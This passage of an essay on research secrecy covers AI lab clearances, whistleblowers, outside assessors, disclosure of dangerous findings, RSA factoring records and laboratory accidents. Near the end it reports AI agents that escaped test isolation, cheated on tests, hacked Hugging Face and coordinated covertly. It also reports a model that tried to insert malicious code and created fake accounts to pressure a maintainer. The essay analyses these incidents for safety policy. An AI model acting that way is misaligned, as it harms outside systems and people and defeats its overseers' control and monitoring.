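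The United States made the mistake of deporting Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military projects. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a communist and took away his security clearance, but they never proved that he was a spy. They kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and deported him in 1955. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead China's missile programme.

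China also had Soviet missiles to copy, so it might have succeeded without Qian, though probably more slowly. After the five-year wait, Qian still knew how to organise research and train engineers, which was his most valuable knowledge. An AI researcher's knowledge of particular methods would go out of date even faster than Qian's, but their skill at finding new methods would stay useful.

Companies could limit the damage by requiring clearances only for people who handle model weights or the most sensitive methods, much as the NSA reportedly wants to do for code-breaking research. That would cover hundreds of people instead of thousands. Executives would need clearances too, because they know a great deal and are hard to supervise. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that an executive who has grown close to a spy may already be unwilling to listen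 to the security team's concerns.

### Staff who warn the public

The rules that stop employees from helping a rival can also stop them from warning the public. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not going to build a bomb, and had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on known terms. It never reached Truman, and Ord writes that the petition encouraged Groves to dismiss many of the signers.

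OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for an alleged leak. He says that he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers, and that the company's real objection was that he had told board members its security was too weak. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting its secrets or punishing a critic, and stricter secrecy would make that harder.

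Two resignations in 2026 drew wide attention. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

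Neither man had to reveal a training method to say this. But someone who wanted to prove that a company was moving too fast might need its internal test results, which could also help a competitor. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly solves this problem by protecting certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't protect those who go to the press.

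Commercial companies also have to disclose things that a secret government project could hide. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The State of AI points out that the risks listed in a prospectus are legal statements to investors. But a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares, and it need not contain the evidence a safety researcher would want.

Fewer independent experts can now judge these warnings. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes how AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities. Researchers at these companies use models months ahead of those available to the public, so even a leading professor may not know what the newest models can do.

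### Outside assessors

Companies can also show their secrets to outsiders who publish only their conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential information from them. OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations in November, and it can also ask them to delay publication.

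METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

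METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, to say whether its own conclusions depended on that evidence, and to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers therefore learned of a disagreement that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private, though they could not check who was right.

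Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so assessors have no settled standard to check a company against. She thinks the evidence has to be public so that researchers can develop one.

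In late November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off".

The US Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1946 by setting up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members could see nuclear secrets. The law required the government's Atomic Energy Commission to keep them fully informed. But the committee became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, and critics said it was too close to the agency it oversaw. Congress abolished it in 1977.

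## How much defenders need the dangerous knowledge

A company that withholds a finding from rivals and criminals usually withholds it from potential victims too. How much the victims lose depends on whether they could have used the finding to protect themselves. Knowing about a software flaw helps them do this far more than knowing a bomb design, and AI findings vary in how much they help.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

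*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* sets out a way to judge whether publishing a finding will cause more misuse than it prevents. Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If most of them would, publication changes little. They then ask whether attackers could understand the finding and what else they would need to use it.

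Dangerous knowledge helps defenders mainly when it leads to a remedy that can reach the people who need it. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy he knew of was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal because a software update can fix it everywhere.

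Publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have made it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Who falls into the zone depends on what a researcher publishes. A new idea is most useful to a skilled team that had missed it, working code to people who couldn't write it, and model weights to people who couldn't pay for the training.

The framework covers only security. A finding that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits, such as economic growth or better medicine.

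### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 groups could use a finding to attack, but only 10 would discover it on their own. Every group that has the finding attacks equally often and picks its targets at random. If nobody publishes the finding, 10 groups attack and no target is protected. If someone publishes it, all 100 groups attack, so total harm falls only if defenders use the finding to protect more than 90 per cent of the targets.

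More generally, if *a* groups would have the finding anyway and *b* groups could use it after publication, publication reduces harm when the share of targets that defenders protect, *d*, is large enough:

*d* > 1 − *a*/*b*

| Invented case | Groups that would have it anyway (*a*) | Groups that could use it if published (*b*) | Share of targets defenders must protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that many hackers would find | 60 | 100 | More than 40% |
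| A software flaw that few hackers would find | 10 | 100 | More than 90% |
| A virus design that takes a skilled laboratory to use | 1 | 20 | More than 95% |

Sharing a finding only with defenders can work better than publishing it or staying silent. In the second case, suppose defenders can protect 60 per cent of the targets. If only they receive the finding, harm falls by 60 per cent, because the same 10 groups attack and most of their attacks fail. If everyone receives it, harm quadruples. But this advantage lasts only until a defender leaks the finding or another attacker discovers it.

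### Bombs, viruses and software flaws

A bomb design is almost useless to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published their research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publication would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a shelter. People who plan shelters need to know how big the explosions are and how fallout spreads, but a government can publish that without explaining how to make a bomb. Nuclear inspectors need to know more, since they have to recognise centrifuge parts, but their employers can teach them privately.

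A country can also use knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge. This gives a government a reason to want the knowledge for itself, but it is a poor reason to publish it, because publication could also inform terrorist groups, which have no cities to retaliate against.

Findings about pathogens vary much more in how useful they are to defenders. Vaccine developers need a pathogen's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, companies designed vaccines within weeks, and Britain authorised one of them that December. Health officials can also use some findings to watch for dangerous strains, which was part of the case for publishing the H5N1 papers. But decades of work have not produced an HIV vaccine, and a paper on how to make a virus that was equally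 hard to vaccinate against would be of little use to doctors, though it might help attackers a great deal.

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and a fix to a website protects all its users immediately. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such a flaw without help. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. They customarily publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that is sooner.

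### Giving defenders a hacking model first

AI models that are good at hacking are also good at finding flaws for defenders to fix. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had not released the model to the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model.

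Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Fixing the flaws proved harder than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May the maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses using a weaker, public Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

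The backlog has grown since then. In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public list of open-source flaws, and Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Since early September the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe real vulnerabilities.

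Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public list behind these figures covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws, which suggests that most are not on the list. Outsiders can't tell how many of those the partners have fixed.

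VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic implied. But there would also be few attacks if giving defenders a head start had worked, so the figure fits either explanation.

The number of duplicates in the list is more worrying because it rose from two to over 1,600 in about two months. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws before anyone deals with Anthropic's reports. If so, attackers can find them too. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long the head start lasts. Counting from April, it would have ended in October or November, around the time Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

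Even a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't updated. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues reported, GLM-5.3 did this cheaply with Firefox. The customary delay before publishing details of a flaw protects users less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the patch.

Anthropic has since started giving more defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that misuse is most likely when users can direct the model, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or a security alert. Business customers can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan code they own. They see the flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack.

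This may be the only practical way to reach enough people. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Giving all of them direct access would almost certainly give it to some attackers too. Biologists face the same problem when they share a dangerous sequence with trusted colleagues, but on a much smaller scale.

### The RSA records of September 2026

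Defenders sometimes need a warning more than technical details. RSA is a widely used method of encrypting messages and signing digital documents. An RSA key contains a number made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who can find those primes can break the key. Longer numbers are harder to factor.

Researchers test how hard it is to factor large numbers on a set of challenge numbers. The record had been 829 bits since 2020, when a team used tens of thousands of machines for a few months. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that a single processor core would have needed about 2,700 years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted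 existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and that both men used idle machines.

With the best known general method, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

The table uses this formula to compare key lengths.

| Length | Work compared with 896 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | One-seventh | Record from 2020 |
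| 862 bits | Two-fifths | Factored on 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 1 | Factored on 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | Still used in some old systems |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | Today's usual minimum |

Someone with many more chips could therefore break a 1024-bit key, and Weis warned that many organisations with large data centres could now do so. Breaking a 2048-bit key would require a much better method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

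Defenders already had a remedy in longer keys. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, notes that the web's certificate system abandoned 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago. The people still at risk mostly have old equipment or software that nobody has updated. They can switch to longer keys without knowing how Lu or Weis set the new factoring records. Those records gave them a reason to hurry, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two primes as proof.

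Attackers learned that existing software works well on graphics chips and that an AI agent can do much of the work of adapting it. McPherrin thought a government might already be able to break a 1024-bit key. The records were probably more useful to less prepared groups, especially those with plenty of chips but no factoring specialists. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge 1024-bit signatures and factor the keys (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

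Publication was still a reasonable choice because most users had already moved to longer keys. However, an eavesdropper who saved messages protected only by a 1024-bit key can read them after breaking that key, even if the owner has since replaced it.

The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affect many more people, who will need time to switch to newer standards. They don't need to know how the attack works either, so they lose little when the companies withhold their methods. Cryptographers lose more, because they would want to check whether a similar attack works on other codes. *Is RSA broken?* describes a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses claimed breaks and tries to calm false alarms. A panel like this could examine a method privately, much as Glasswing's partners use a model that the public can't.

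### When there is little to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe worried most about AI that imitates people. In one case they describe, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Telling everyone to distrust what they hear would also make them doubt genuine calls.

Software that detects fakes would help, and a model that is good at producing them may also be good at spotting them. Researchers published Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news, partly for this reason. But when they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter fakes in the same way. Protecting telephone users would also require monitoring their calls, and the software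 would sometimes flag real people as fake.

The defenders in these cases are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably discover the relevant methods themselves. Publication therefore helps them less than it helps fraudsters who have no researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument, written in 2020, years before Glasswing, still applies to imitation, but publishing research on how AI finds software flaws is now much more useful to defenders than their examples suggest.

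Some protection doesn't depend on recognising a fake. For example, a bank can confirm a large transfer by calling the customer on a number it already has. At one of Glasswing's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The bank benefited from a capable model, but it didn't need instructions for imitating a voice.

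### Access for safety researchers

If an AI model is dangerous because of a fault in the model itself, the remedy is to change the model. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a developer could delay publication until researchers have fixed the fault. Those researchers would need access to the model before the public has it.

Defenders also need access to the strongest models. Researchers can't learn how a model hides its intentions by studying one too weak to do so, and a remedy that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. Open-weight models are only a partial substitute because they are less capable than the best closed ones.

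How much access researchers need depends on what they want to find out. They can test whether a model lies by asking it questions. To learn why it lies, they may need its full written reasoning, its weights and a record of how the developer trained it. They seldom need the methods that make training cheaper, which are among the secrets Aschenbrenner most wants to protect. A company could therefore share a good deal with safety researchers without revealing those methods. But METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating relied on evidence that could have helped competitors.

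Publishing a safety method differs from publishing an attack because the developers most likely to cause an accident are the ones who most need the method. It can therefore make sense to share it even with a rival. Similarly, in 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a public speech describing the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of US nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt its own.

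Some AI safety methods also make AI systems more powerful, whereas a lock on a bomb only makes it safer. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models behave as people want, but it also made language models much more useful. This helped companies sell the models and gave them more reason to build stronger ones.

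## When the research itself is the danger

Research can cause accidents even when no one intends harm. A physicist can start a chain reaction by dropping a neutron-reflecting brick onto a plutonium core, and a virologist can carry a virus home without knowing it. Such accidents are development hazards. Keeping the knowledge from outsiders can hinder attackers, who have to learn how something works before misusing it, but it does little to prevent these accidents.

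### Two deaths at Los Alamos

On the night of 21 August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and he wanted to see how close he could bring it to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the pile, the reaction started, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

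Nine months later, Louis Slotin did a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to keep two halves of a metal shell from closing around it. The screwdriver slipped. An account quoted in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* describes a blue light and a wave of intense heat. Slotin knocked the halves apart with his hands, which stopped the reaction, but he died nine days later. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists stacking a reflector by hand as the cause of both accidents and records no physical damage from either.

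Slotin understood the danger as well as anyone and had advised on similar experiments at Oak Ridge. He needed a safer procedure, not more information. After his death, Los Alamos scientists did these experiments by remote control.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Los Alamos accidents killed only people in the room. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller had raised the possibility of an accident that would kill everyone. He asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

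A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot region loses it. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates, using assumptions that made ignition look easier than they expected. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, and they found that this loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. They still wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". By then the United States had exploded several bombs, relying on earlier versions of the calculation.

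The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but in another calculation, in 1954, American bomb designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of about six. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Because both calculations were secret, few people outside the weapons programme could have found a mistake in either.

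### Infections that began in laboratories

Someone infected in a laboratory can carry the pathogen outside. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, became the last person known to have died of the disease. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia the year before. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus at work. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed the mother of one of the researchers.

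The 1977 flu may be an example on a much larger scale. A type of flu that had vanished in 1957 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. By one common estimate, it killed about 700,000 people. Flu viruses normally mutate as they circulate, but this one closely matched samples from around 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer for most of the time since then.

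Some scientists suspect that a laboratory accident caused the outbreak. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, thought a trial of a vaccine containing live virus was more likely. In either case, people studying or trying to prevent flu were probably responsible. But Rozo and Gronvall pointed out that nobody seems to have made the virus more dangerous, so the outbreak is weak evidence about the particular risks of gain-of-function research.

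### How likely a laboratory pandemic is

The best-known estimate of the pandemic risk from gain-of-function research on flu comes from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby. American high-security laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year). In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infection with a contagious new flu virus would start a pandemic. The last row of the table extends their figures to ten laboratories working for ten years.

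| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Chance of a pandemic in 100 laboratory-years | 1% | 11% |

A pandemic could kill many millions of people, so even a small chance of one means a high expected death toll. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated it at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

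Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 experiments had started the argument, objected that these records came from laboratories with weaker protections than his own. His staff were vaccinated, had antiviral drugs and used special equipment. He estimated that research like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a risk over three million times smaller than the low estimate in the table.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that Fouchier had assumed large benefits from each safety measure without enough evidence. His estimate also leaves out the possibility that his reasoning was wrong. Ord and two colleagues had argued in 2010 that when an estimated probability is this small, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed is usually much larger. A one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier had badly misjudged his laboratory would account for most of the danger.

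Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on four infections, none with a modified flu virus. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed the research for the US government, mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones because there was too little data on human error to estimate the absolute risk well.

### American policy since 2014

Three mishaps in the summer of 2014 damaged confidence in American laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS.

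The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and had its health department review risky proposals one by one, but only a few projects went through this review. Covid-19 brought more attention to the issue because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025, an executive order by President Trump suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

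The July 2026 policy turned that suspension into a ban on the most dangerous work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The ban covers recreating extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu virus, and creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The U.S. government gave its agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension lasts at least until they do.

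Forty projects that the order stopped are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网, and critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new policy is so uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gronvall says the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than ban research that could help prevent disease.

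Whatever its faults, a funding ban can prevent an accident that secrecy can't, because it stops the experiment instead of hiding the result.

### AI models that broke out of their tests

The Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they understood how air gains and loses energy. Nobody can calculate everything an AI model will do from its weights, so developers have to run the model to find out. If it behaves harmfully, the harm may start during training or testing, before the company has decided whether to release it.

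In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including a research model it never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

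The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously believed that only one or two were involved. Each agent was a separate copy of a model working on a task, and the agents used a shared computer system as a message board. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

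The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check their method. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in, and a few tried to stop it.

OpenAI had run these tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later restored the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor after studying what went wrong, so the monitor might be less effective against a new kind of misbehaviour.

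The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an accident that month. AISI (2026) found that during a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project and had created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its testing by the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

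Both organisations were looking for dangerous abilities so they could prepare for them, which is also why flu researchers made H5N1 more contagious. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear during safety testing. But stopping the tests would not solve the problem, because a company that skipped them could release a dangerous model without knowing it.

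The problem may be getting worse. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think researchers can fix this, and others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the article gives few details of the tests, but the July accidents make the sources' account more believable.

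OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed a training run. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

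Some people in the industry favour keeping the strongest models within the companies and selling only limited products based on them. This would help against criminals and rivals who distil models, but it would not have prevented the July accident, which was caused mainly by a model that OpenAI was already keeping in-house.

### How far the comparison with pathogens goes

A virus and an AI model can both harm people outside the laboratory without anyone intending it, but they escape in different ways. A virus gets out through a torn glove, a faulty filter or an infected worker, and it doesn't look for another way out if those routes are closed. After staff rebuilt the system that the OpenAI agents had used as a message board, the agents looked for and found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

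This makes it harder to design a safe laboratory for AI. Biologists use four standard levels of containment, from an ordinary workbench to sealed rooms where staff wear suits with their own air supply. NIH has had biosafety guidelines for nearly 50 years and has proposed extending them from genetically engineered material to all biohazards (NIH, 2026). An air filter that stops one virus will usually stop a similar one next year, but a barrier that contains one AI model may fail against a more capable one. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its models, but the agents got past them by finding software flaws that nobody knew about.

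AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the four biosafety levels. Each company decides for itself how strictly to isolate a model, who watches it and when to stop a test. OpenAI, for example, now expects staff who receive the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Developers also lack the kind of record that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, so nobody can estimate how many serious accidents to expect per year of testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR found dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. Even a good log might not help much in predicting accidents, because each new model can do things the previous one couldn't.

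In other respects, an AI accident is easier to deal with. OpenAI could stop its tests and lock away the research model's weights, whereas nobody can recall a virus that is spreading between people. Investigators could also read what the agents had written to each other and run similar tests again with better safeguards. These advantages would mostly disappear if a model copied its weights to computers its developer didn't control. So far, laboratory pathogens have killed people, while the July accidents did much less harm.

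### How secrecy can make an accident worse

Secrecy can keep people from seeing a danger in their own work, as it did for the Oak Ridge workers who stored uranium unsafely. The army didn't want Richard Feynman to warn them. Before he left Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had told him to answer any resistance by saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the army agreed (Chemjobber, 2013, quoting Feynman's memoirs). The army gave way, and Feynman explained the danger to the staff.

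Soviet secrecy interfered with the response to an anthrax leak in 1979. The bacteria escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat to hide a weapons programme that broke an international treaty, so local doctors had to treat the victims without knowing that they had inhaled the bacteria. Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

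One team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused a system to fail, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. OpenAI doesn't blame secrecy, and ordinary poor communication could explain what happened. Still, dividing staff into compartments, as General Groves did, would make a warning less likely to reach someone who understood it.

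Outsiders also helped uncover the accident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard about it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators spent a total of six days at the company, looking mostly at one week in July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes that OpenAI had chosen that week. Even with these limits, the investigators showed how large the attack had been.

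Secrecy can also reduce the number of accidents, because publishing a dangerous experiment may lead other laboratories to repeat it. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's high estimate, one laboratory working for ten years has about a 1.2 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, compared with 11 per cent for ten laboratories. This is also a reason to withhold a method that would let many more developers build a dangerous AI model. But secrecy does not make the first developer safer, and that developer may also have the strongest model and the fewest outsiders able to check its work.

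Companies can share information about accidents without publishing everything. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares lessons from accidents with all of the companies. It keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential. AI companies could do something similar, since a report on how a model escaped a test seldom needs to explain how the company trained it. The report might reveal a software flaw, but the company could give the software's maker time to fix it before sharing the report.
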